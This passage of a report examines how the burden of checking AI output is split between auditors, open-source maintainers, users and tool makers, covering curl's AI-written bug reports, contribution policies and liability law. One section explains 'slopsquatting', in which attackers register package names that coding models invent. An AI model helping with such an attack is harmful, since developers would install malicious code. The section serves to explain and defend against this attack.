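| Misuse of output | The result is sound but the auditor misreads it | A tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of everything in them |
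| Non-compliant methodology | The tool works and the auditor follows instructions, but the firm's method doesn't meet auditing standards | A firm overstates how much a quick screening of every item proves about each one |

Reading the output better would help prevent misuse, but an auditor who correctly follows a bad method has no particular reason to notice the problem. The FRC's remedy for bad methods is to involve the firm's methodology staff while the tool is being developed. For misuse, it recommends training, review by colleagues and tools that explain their output.

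The FRC lists four ways to mitigate the risk of deficient output: good design, a certification process that tests the tool for a particular use, training and rules for staff, and human review. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. If a tool has performed consistently well in tests, the auditors using it may need to review its output less. They may need to review it more if they write their own prompts, because central testing is then a weaker guide to how the tool will perform. The FRC would accept a higher risk of deficient output from a tool that reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives do.

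#### A tool that chooses which contracts to test

One of the FRC's two examples is a tool for auditing revenue. Auditors usually test only a sample of a company's contracts, and the imaginary audit firm in the example wants AI to pick the contracts most likely to involve misstated revenue.

The tool divides each contract into numbered passages. A language model extracts those that may indicate risk, using a prompt written by specialists. Some signs of risk are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. The model uses a separate prompt to evaluate each sign that needs judgment, such as whether a variable payment has been treated cautiously enough. A calculator then combines the signs into a score. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and can see which signs raised its score.

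The firm identifies four ways this could go wrong. The prompt might specify the wrong passages, the model might extract the wrong ones or misjudge those it extracts, and the firm might set the weights or the threshold badly. To limit these risks, the firm requires the model to cite the numbered passages and refer uncertain cases to the auditor. The model can also look up technical material that the firm has selected. Audit and accounting specialists help choose the signs and their weights. The firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, on contracts from different sectors, including some ambiguous ones to see whether the model refers them. Auditors learn when the tool is suitable and must use prompts from the firm's library.

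The auditor only considers whether the results as a whole fit what she knows about the company, and nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. In the FRC's other example, where a tool summarises board minutes, she has to read all the minutes herself. The firm can review the contracts less closely because it has measured the tool's performance and because she then tests the contracts the tool selects.

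Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of a company's 1,000 contracts are high-risk. A high threshold selects 60 contracts, of which 35 are high-risk, so recall is 70 per cent and precision is 58 per cent. A lower threshold selects 150, of which 46 are high-risk, so recall is 92 per cent and precision is 31 per cent. The auditor has to test 90 more contracts to find 11 more high-risk ones.

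The firm also plans for misuse of the tool. An auditor might run tests that don't address a contract's particular risks, or assume she can ignore contracts below the threshold. Showing her the signs behind each score helps with the first problem, and training helps with both. The main risk to the methodology is that the firm overrates the tool, so specialists and the certification team compare it with other ways of choosing a sample.

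This approach is weakest for the contracts that the tool doesn't select. The firm uses its own tests to estimate how many risky contracts the tool misses, but a new client's contracts may differ from those in the tests. The auditor has to watch for signs of this, though she mainly sees the contracts that the tool selected. Testing a small random sample of the rest would be a more direct check, but the FRC's example doesn't include one.

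The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an earlier example of auditors learning from a false alarm. A tool looked for unusual entries in a retailer's books and flagged some whose amounts were uncommon for their description. The amounts were correct, but the auditors realised that the similar entries the tool had not flagged might be the odd ones. They found that these were genuine transactions recorded with the wrong descriptions, an error they would have missed if they had dismissed the flags.

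#### Less paperwork for checked output

The same document, published in June 2025, covers what firms should record about their AI tools, such as how they work, which version the auditor used and why the firm trusts them. The FRC says it may be appropriate to record less when an auditor uses a language model to research a company's business and then checks all the output against the cited sources, because the checking makes it less relevant that AI was involved.

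This lets firms either show that the tool is reliable or verify what it produced. Checking a two-page research note against its sources is probably less work than testing the tool that wrote it, but testing is the only practical option for a tool that scores thousands of contracts.

### The PCAOB's position and QC 1000

The PCAOB has no auditing standard specifically about AI. Its recent changes to AS 1105 and to AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, concern technology-assisted analysis in general. An auditor who uses such analysis to test transactions must investigate the items it identifies and decide whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. CalCPA notes that audit firms believe the existing standards permit AI, but that the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed this. The same article reports that inspectors have recently faulted firms for not documenting how they calibrated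 AI tools that look for unusual entries, but it doesn't identify the inspection reports.

Firms have reason to want more clarity. One PCAOB board member has warned that if inspectors demand exhaustive records about each AI model, an AI-assisted test could cost more to defend than sampling by hand. In November 2025 another member, Christina Ho, said that the regulator had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the board's new leaders dropped almost all pending rule-writing projects in May 2026 but kept one that monitors technology in auditing. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*,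 2026).

For now, the PCAOB's main new requirement for audit firms is QC 1000, a standard on how they control the quality of their own work. Each firm must identify what could go wrong in its audits, respond to those risks, and monitor whether the responses work. The standard addresses firms' growing use of technology, among other changes. Once a year, the firm must evaluate its whole quality control system and report to the PCAOB, and key personnel must certify the evaluation. Section 404 requires much the same of a company's management, but the QC 1000 report isn't public, so investors can't use it to compare firms.

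The PCAOB adopted the standard in May 2024 and later delayed its effective date by a year (PCAOB, 2025). It relaxed the standard in September 2026. Under the amendments, a firm that finds a fault in one audit has to look for similar faults in others only if the first could have left the opinion without enough evidence or made it wrong (PCAOB, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, approved the amendments on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

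The narrower search for similar faults saves work but may work poorly for AI tools, because a faulty prompt in a firm's library can affect every audit that uses it, whereas a careless auditor may spoil one. A fault that did little harm in one audit may also do more in the next. The PCAOB also wants its inspections to focus more on firms' quality control. That could expose a badly tested tool sooner than examining audits one at a time, if inspectors still review enough audit files to check whether the controls work in practice.

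### A consulting report outside the system

Deloitte is one of the four largest audit firms, but its Australian welfare report was consulting work, so none of these checks applied. No executive had to certify the report, audit standards didn't require a second partner to approve it, and no audit regulator would have picked it for inspection. The report's errors included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment and references to research that didn't exist.

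An outsider, Chris Rudge, exposed them, and after Deloitte's partial refund the department still bore roughly A$340,000 of the cost.

A second partner might not have caught the false references, since the role is to question the main judgments, not to open every source. The FRC's advice on checked output is more relevant here. Comparing each footnote with the source list Deloitte's team already had would probably have exposed the invented references before the department received the report.

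## How do software projects divide it between contributors, maintainers and users?

Open-source licences let anyone copy and change software for free, but they disclaim all warranties. Users can therefore seldom recover money from the people who wrote the software, as investors sometimes can from a careless auditor. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, leaves the user with the "entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the program. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, writes that open-source projects typically give "no guarantees at all", so no law forces his team to fix a flaw.

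Users bear the risk, but they don't decide what goes into the software. A contributor is the producer who proposes a change, and a maintainer is the gatekeeper, often unpaid, who accepts ("merges") it or turns it down. By Stenberg's estimate, curl has 30 billion installations, so a maintainer's check serves far more recipients than the five who received the housing memo. Hardly any of them pay for it. The exceptions are companies that buy support contracts from some of curl's developers, which oblige those developers to provide secure releases.

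### How false reports ended curl's bug bounty

Curl's worst trouble with AI came from people who claimed to have found security flaws. The person who sends such a report is its producer, and the maintainers are the recipients. Curl began paying for genuine reports in 2019 through the website HackerOne. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), this "bug bounty" had turned up 81 real flaws and paid out just over $90,000 by July 2025.

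By then about 20 per cent of the year's reports were AI-generated "slop", and only about 5 per cent of all reports had described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the seven people on the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so a false alarm could use up between one and a half and 12 hours in total. Some of the team had only three hours a week for curl, and eight such reports had arrived in one week.

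The senders risked very little. Even if only one AI-written report in 100 had won the average award of about $1,100, senders would have made an average of $11 per report for a few minutes' work. A refundable $12 fee would have made this unprofitable on average, at no cost to honest researchers. Stenberg considered a fee but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. A fee also wouldn't have deterred the many senders who, he believed, sincerely thought they were helping.

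The project tried less drastic measures first. In May 2025 it began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and instantly banned those whose reports it judged to be slop, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. But banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg also published a list of the bogus reports, and curl later warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public", as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Many reporters use pseudonyms, which makes public ridicule a weak deterrent.

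Curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) said the decision was an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time. Fewer reports came in over the next two weeks, though Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February 2026 mentions that slop had already reached the new inbox. By the end of February he had called the move to GitHub a mistake, in *curl security moves again*, and in March curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

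### Why code caused less trouble than reports

AI-assisted code was less of a burden, because some 200 automated test jobs run on each change proposed to curl before a person looks at it. The jobs build the program on different systems and check whether it behaves as it should. This verification takes almost none of a maintainer's time, and the contributor can see and deal with any failures.

A security report written in prose doesn't pass through any such filter, so a person has to work out whether the claim is true. The nearest equivalent is a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw when the maintainers run it. They need one anyway, to turn into a test for the fix. Stenberg says a reporter who leaves it out pushes that work "to the receiving end". Writing one used to be a hard part of a researcher's job, but he says AI has reduced it to "a prompt or two".

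Tests catch only the kinds of failure someone has thought of. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that curl's tests had missed. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was only the third that the curl project had graded "high" since 2021.

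### From false reports to true ones

In March 2026, the reports began coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that described a real vulnerability recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, the level before AI slop (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Almost all the reports now involved AI. By May the team was receiving more than one a day. On one public holiday it received 18 in 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, weekly email, 18 May 2026).

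Ending the bounty may have helped, but better tools probably explain most of the improvement. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. In *New problem*, he told the Swedish electronics site etn.se that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that would explain the improvement.

By October 2026 Stenberg considered slop "practically gone". He reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by 17 November, as many as its bug bounty had found in more than six years. In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week and 5 per cent were genuine, or about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. In 2026 it confirmed nearly two a week.

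A true report takes maintainers more work than a false one, because they are done with a false report once they reject it. If the report is true, they have to agree how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find out which release introduced the flaw, and publish an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that he was spending almost all his days on this work, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

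So the burden has largely moved from false reports to true ones, but many of the true ones matter very little. In November the OSS Scanner, which curl had by then joined as a project, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email:

| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

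The scanner's precision was 11 per cent for vulnerabilities and 91 per cent for bugs of any kind. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities, of which the curl project accepted one. Stenberg says both AI tools and human reporters are poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. The tools also find real flaws by trying strange combinations of curl's options, but fixing these flaws protects almost nobody because people are unlikely to use those combinations.

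#### Rationing the maintainers' time

Curl stopped taking vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. The project issues its own entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Before the break, it was told that the list's rules required an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases. It went ahead anyway, and no such case came up. Stenberg kept up support for paying customers during the break and thought this might prompt worried companies to sign up. None did, and he concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected to get the fixes without paying.

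Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before a release fixes it. Users therefore bear slightly more risk, but they can also do some of the checking. In its vulnerability disclosure policy, curl now also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice", because AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

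### What three projects ask of contributors

Other projects have put more of their rules in writing. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted its policy after what *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions" increased during 2025. In June 2025, QEMU, which lets one type of computer run software made for another, adopted a ban on any contribution believed to contain AI-generated content. Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging if they submit none of its output. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, a discussion of LLVM's draft, Kant (2025) called QEMU's policy "much stricter" but noted that it allows exceptions.

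| | Linux kernel | LLVM | QEMU (2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the work | A human signs it off and takes full responsibility | The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable | A human signs it off |
| What the contributor discloses | Tools that created a meaningful part of the work or found the bug | Substantial amounts of tool-generated content | Nothing, since AI content isn't allowed |
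| What the contributor must do or understand | Review all AI-generated code | Read and review all of it, and be able to answer questions about it | Know where the code came from |

The "Signed-off-by" line that the kernel and QEMU require certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It doesn't certify that the code works, so it means something different from a lawyer's signature under Rule 11. QEMU banned code from language models because its maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly certify where it came from. The ban keeps out good AI-written code along with bad, and doesn't address mistakes that people make without AI.

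The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits AI-generated code responsible for reviewing it, and forbids AI agents to add the sign-off. Its rules are stricter for bugs that an AI assistant finds. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, test it, and state anything it couldn't test. It may not send anything itself, so a person has to look at the result first. The document's reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

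LLVM mainly asks contributors to review and understand what they submit. Its requirement that they answer questions about their work is probably more useful than the review, because a contributor can read every line and still miss a fault, while a maintainer can check for understanding with a single question. That check fails if the contributor pastes back a chatbot's answer, which LLVM discourages. The policy also bans agents that act without human approval, and bars AI from the easy tasks set aside for newcomers to learn on. It cites as a good example a contribution that included a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler change preserves the meaning of the code.

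Under LLVM's "golden rule", a contribution must be worth more than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. This resembles the comparison of costs in accident law, except that the maintainers apply the test themselves, although their own time is at stake. If they decide that a change fails, they ask the contributor to justify it or make it smaller and simpler. They can label it "extractive" so that other reviewers give it lower priority, and moderators can eventually lock the discussion.

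Rules for disclosing AI use have been harder to settle. The Linux 7.0 edition of *AI Coding Assistants* specified an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the tag be shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. When someone submitted a patch to the kernel's *Documentation* to drop the requirement altogether, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

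The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to mention tools that wrote a meaningful part of a change or found the problem it fixes, though the November 2026 copy of the rules has no section on tagging such changes. A tag helps reviewers most when only some changes carry it. All of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl received in the months before October involved AI, so its old question about AI use would no longer help anyone choose which to read first.

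### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that a developer installs by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI coding tools sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it fails and does little harm, but anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns which names the tools tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for developers to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting".

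Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that people would install such a package. Chatbots kept recommending one called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist, so he registered the name and uploaded an empty package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for a research project by the Chinese company Alibaba also included it, so the chatbots' mistake had spread to a document that people would trust.

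In the largest measurement, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, and compared the packages named with lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7 per cent were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was about 5 per cent for commercial models and about 22 per cent for open ones. Some of the names appeared only when the researchers asked a model which packages its code needed, so the rate in the code alone may have been lower.

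Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's probably invent fewer names, but they may still repeat the ones they invent. The researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, and 43 per cent of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find promising names by putting ordinary questions to the tools that developers use.

A developer can catch a made-up package name, like a false citation, by looking it up and finding nothing, but only until an attacker registers the name. After that, she has to check whether the package is the right one by looking at its age, publisher and source code, or by following a link from the documentation of the software she wants to use. Doing this for every new package is tedious, and a company can spare its developers the work by letting them install only from an approved list.

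The tool maker can act earlier and for all its users at once. Before a tool recommends a package, it can check the name against the registry's list, which takes almost no effort and rules out names that nobody has registered. It can also warn about packages that are only a few days old. Spracklen and colleagues reduced the number of invented names by training models further on real ones, but this made the code worse.

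Only a registry can stop the attack regardless of which tool the developer uses. It could reserve names that models often invent, or hold new packages with those names for inspection. Two hundred thousand names would be easy to store, but new models will invent different ones, and honest developers will later want some of the reserved names. Registries also have limited budgets and charge nothing for most packages. It makes sense for tool makers to do the routine check, since their products lead developers to request these names, and for registries to act quickly on malicious packages that get through.

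### The Cyber Resilience Act

Licences can place the risk on users only as far as the law allows. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, places security duties on manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A company that builds curl into a television can't satisfy those duties by citing the disclaimer in curl's licence.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the components it takes from others, so that they don't make its product insecure. This expressly includes free software that nobody supplies commercially. The amount of diligence required depends on the risk. The Act's preamble suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, or running further tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must fix it in its own product,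 report it to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The manufacturer's duties are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the component. They don't apply to people who contribute to open-source projects they aren't responsible for, or to developers who publish free software without making money from it. One advantage of giving these duties to the manufacturer is that it knows how its product uses the component. For example, a television maker can tell whether its sets ever upload a file, while curl's maintainers grade flaws without knowing how anyone uses curl.

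The Act created a category with lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. It can't be fined for breaking these rules. Only a legal person can be a steward, and curl isn't one. Stenberg describes it as "loosely connected people on the Internet" with a common goal.

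Few of these duties apply yet. Under the Act's timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including due diligence over components and the article on stewards |

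The reporting duty already covers products that were on sale before it took effect. But until the end of 2027, a manufacturer that adopts an open-source component without examining it does not break the Act's due diligence rules.

When that duty begins, maintainers could have more reports to read. Thousands of manufacturers use curl, and if each of them scans it with similar AI tools, many will find the same flaws and report them separately. They would duplicate work, like five recipients each checking the same memo, but on a larger scale and with one small team receiving all the results. The obligation to share fixes should save the maintainers some work, but the Act doesn't require manufacturers to pay them for the rest, or to check whether someone else has already reported a flaw before they report it.

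## What do the companies that make the AI tools owe?

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude disclaim warranties much as the volunteers who give curl away do, even though many people pay for the companies' products. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and any use is at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) say that users shouldn't rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". Users might meet OpenAI's terms by reading the output carefully, but Anthropic's terms call for verifying it.

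### What the terms leave to the user

Both companies apply this to agents as well as text. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people who use its personal agents, called Dots, are responsible for what the agents do, including any purchases. Users must set limits and review the agents' actions and communications. Setting limits matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a user who reviews an email after an agent has sent it can no longer stop it.

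Businesses get similar terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* make them "solely responsible" for evaluating output. Anthropic's terms, in a copy that a reseller stored in 2025, also require business customers to warn their own users to check factual claims. A company that builds a legal research tool on Claude would have to give that warning to the lawyers who use it.

The terms also limit what users can recover. OpenAI caps its liability at what the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is higher, and Anthropic sets the same cap but counts only six months of payments. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, where the law allows such caps. The caps don't bind a recipient who never agreed to them. But if the recipient sues the tool maker, OpenAI's terms require a business user to cover the cost, and Anthropic's consumer terms require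 individual users to cover it too.

OpenAI does accept one kind of loss, covering business customers when someone sues them because its output infringes intellectual property rights. The cover lapses if the customer ignored or switched off relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A tool maker could offer similar cover for invented sources, provided the customer ran a citation check. This would be harder to price, since the same false citation can do no harm to one customer and lead to a lawsuit against another.

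### Warnings in court

*Walters v. OpenAI* tested how far such warnings protect a tool maker. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and realised within 90 minutes that it had made up this accusation. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

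The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. It also found that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage and hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, either of which would have been enough to defeat his claim. Walters argued that releasing a tool known to make things up was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect the company.

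This makes *Walters* a poor guide to cases in which someone believes the output. Goldman points out that if warnings are always enough, no suit of this kind can succeed. He adds that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard by which courts would judge its care. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks warnings may carry less weight as people trust AI more. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the ruling has the benefit of encouraging companies to be open about their products' faults. But a warning reaches only the user. If Riehl had published the accusation, his readers wouldn't have seen the warning, and Walters couldn't have checked the claim before it spread.

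Later cases have gone less well for tool makers. In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The decision lets the case continue but doesn't settle who is right. One issue is "actual malice", which means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving it, in which the chatbot's own output allegedly incriminates its maker. A court that accepted this evidence would be relying on the kind of output that, according to *Walters*, a reasonable user would verify.

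A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google was challenging the ruling in June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

#### Air Canada's chatbot

A business that answers customers through its own chatbot has a weaker excuse. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

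Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, the type of claim that *Hedley Byrne* made possible in England.

The answer from Air Canada's chatbot had included a link to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada could also check the chatbot's answers most easily, by comparing them with its own policy. OpenAI had no comparable record to check a claim about Mark Walters against. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, a business that builds a chatbot on another company's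 model will be liable to its customers for the chatbot's errors, while the model's maker limits what the business can recover.

### The EU's division between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act divides some of these duties by law between providers and deployers, regardless of their contract. A provider, roughly the tool maker, develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, roughly the producer, uses the system in its work. The duties below cover "high-risk" systems, such as one that helps a city decide who qualifies for housing benefit.

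| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it could mean for housing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that give the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known limits, and output that deployers can interpret | The instructions warn that the system is less accurate for self-employed applicants |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | A caseworker can see which records led to a refusal and reverse it |
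| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, oversight by competent people with training and authority, and monitoring | The city gives self-employed applicants' cases to experienced staff and tells the provider about serious faults |

This works like the payroll firm's report that lists the controls its clients must operate. The city needs the provider's accuracy figures to plan its checks well, but the provider can't make the city give its caseworkers enough time.

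These rules don't cover most of the errors in briefs, papers and consulting reports, because a chatbot that helps with ordinary drafting isn't normally high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs. A company that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. OpenAI's consumer terms already forbid using output about a person to make decisions about housing, credit or employment, among other things.

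None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems that people use online, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability or cap it at $100.

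Htin says the directive requires courts to presume that an AI system caused an injury when technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that the link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

A third party's failure to check doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective diagnostic tool misleads a doctor and injures a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the claim.

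But the directive doesn't cover most of the losses that false citations cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes. It also excludes pure financial loss, so it wouldn't help a council that paid for a flawed report or a client who lost a case over a fake precedent. The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product, which may make it hard to sue over a chatbot's false statement even when someone is hurt. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

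People with other losses have to rely on contracts and national law. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive with a presumption of fault covering a broader range of damage, but later withdrew it (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, 2026).

### A model of who should pay

De Chiara and colleagues use an economic model to compare liability for the developer with liability for the user. The user is an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that benefits her but may harm a client. She can buy an AI recommendation, which is either sound or a hallucination no better than a coin toss. She can also pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and never flags a sound recommendation. The developer can spend money to make sound recommendations more likely, but the user can't see whether it has done so. In the model, both the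 developer and the user can pay for any harm in full.

If the expert using the tool is liable for errors, she checks as much as she should, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because she won't pay extra for an improvement she can't see. The developer does invest if it is liable, but the expert may then check too little because the developer will pay for errors, or too much if she worries about her reputation. Making the expert liable can therefore be better only when the value of the checking it leads to outweighs the lost investment.

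That can happen when the tool is good enough to use but not yet good enough to trust. In De Chiara and colleagues' graph, which uses invented figures, user liability gives the better result if the tool starts out sound between about 14 and 65 per cent of the time, and developer liability is better above that. A tool that is sound 65 per cent of the time gives the right recommendation about 83 per cent of the time, because some of its random guesses are also right. Developer liability is also better whenever the risk is low enough that the expert would sensibly take it without advice.

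They also consider making the developer liable only if the user has checked the output, a rule similar to the conditions on OpenAI's copyright cover. Users then check too often, just to shift liability to the developer. Once the tool is accurate enough that users stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing.

Current terms of use put nearly all the loss on users, and the model's prediction that developers therefore won't invest in accuracy is too strong. In *Walters*, OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters didn't rebut this. Real developers compete, whereas the model has only one, and outside tests give buyers some idea of how accurate the tools are. De Chiara and colleagues find that if accuracy is public, user liability leads both sides to take the right amount of care. Accuracy figures like those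 that Article 13 requires could therefore partly substitute for developer liability, provided that the tests resemble the user's own tasks. The model is less informative about recipients, because in it the client never gets a chance to check.

### A duty to make output checkable

Even if users do the checking, tool makers decide how long it takes. In *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden*, Raworth (2026) accepts that lawyers are responsible for what they file, but wants vendors to be responsible for making the tool's output practical to verify. He says a lawyer should be able to open the source of each claim, read the surrounding passage, and see which documents the tool searched, which it couldn't read, and what was expected but missing. Raworth co-founded Mary Technology, which sells software that organises the facts of a case and displays gaps and contradictions, so he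 would gain if buyers demanded these features.

Suppose a link to the right passage cuts the time to check a citation from six minutes to two. For a memo with 40 citations, that saves two hours and 40 minutes, worth about £213 at £80 an hour, each time someone checks it. The tool maker builds the feature only once. Showing the limits of the search could help even more, because links can't reveal an omission. If a tool reports that it couldn't read 30 of 400 scanned letters, the lawyer knows which ones to read herself.

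Providing links doesn't ensure that anyone opens them, as the Air Canada case shows, and a page full of links may make a weak answer look well supported. Raworth proposes that firms test a product on a case they already know, without telling the vendor about the gaps and conflicts in the file. They can then measure what the product misses and how long their lawyers take to get usable work from it. Any firm with an old case file can run this test, including on Raworth's own product.

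### Whether the user becomes a scapegoat

Htin makes a stronger complaint, that a duty of human oversight can turn the user into a "liability sponge" for design faults. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver's conduct is hard to defend, but Htin argues that people predictably lose concentration when watching a system that nearly always works, so a design that depends on their constant attention is itself at fault.

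Htin would presume the developer negligent when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This gives developers a reason to adopt such standards, but a company could complete all the paperwork and still sell a tool whose output users can't realistically check. A more useful test would be whether a trained user with a realistic amount of time could have caught the error, since blaming a user who couldn't have caught it won't prevent the next one.

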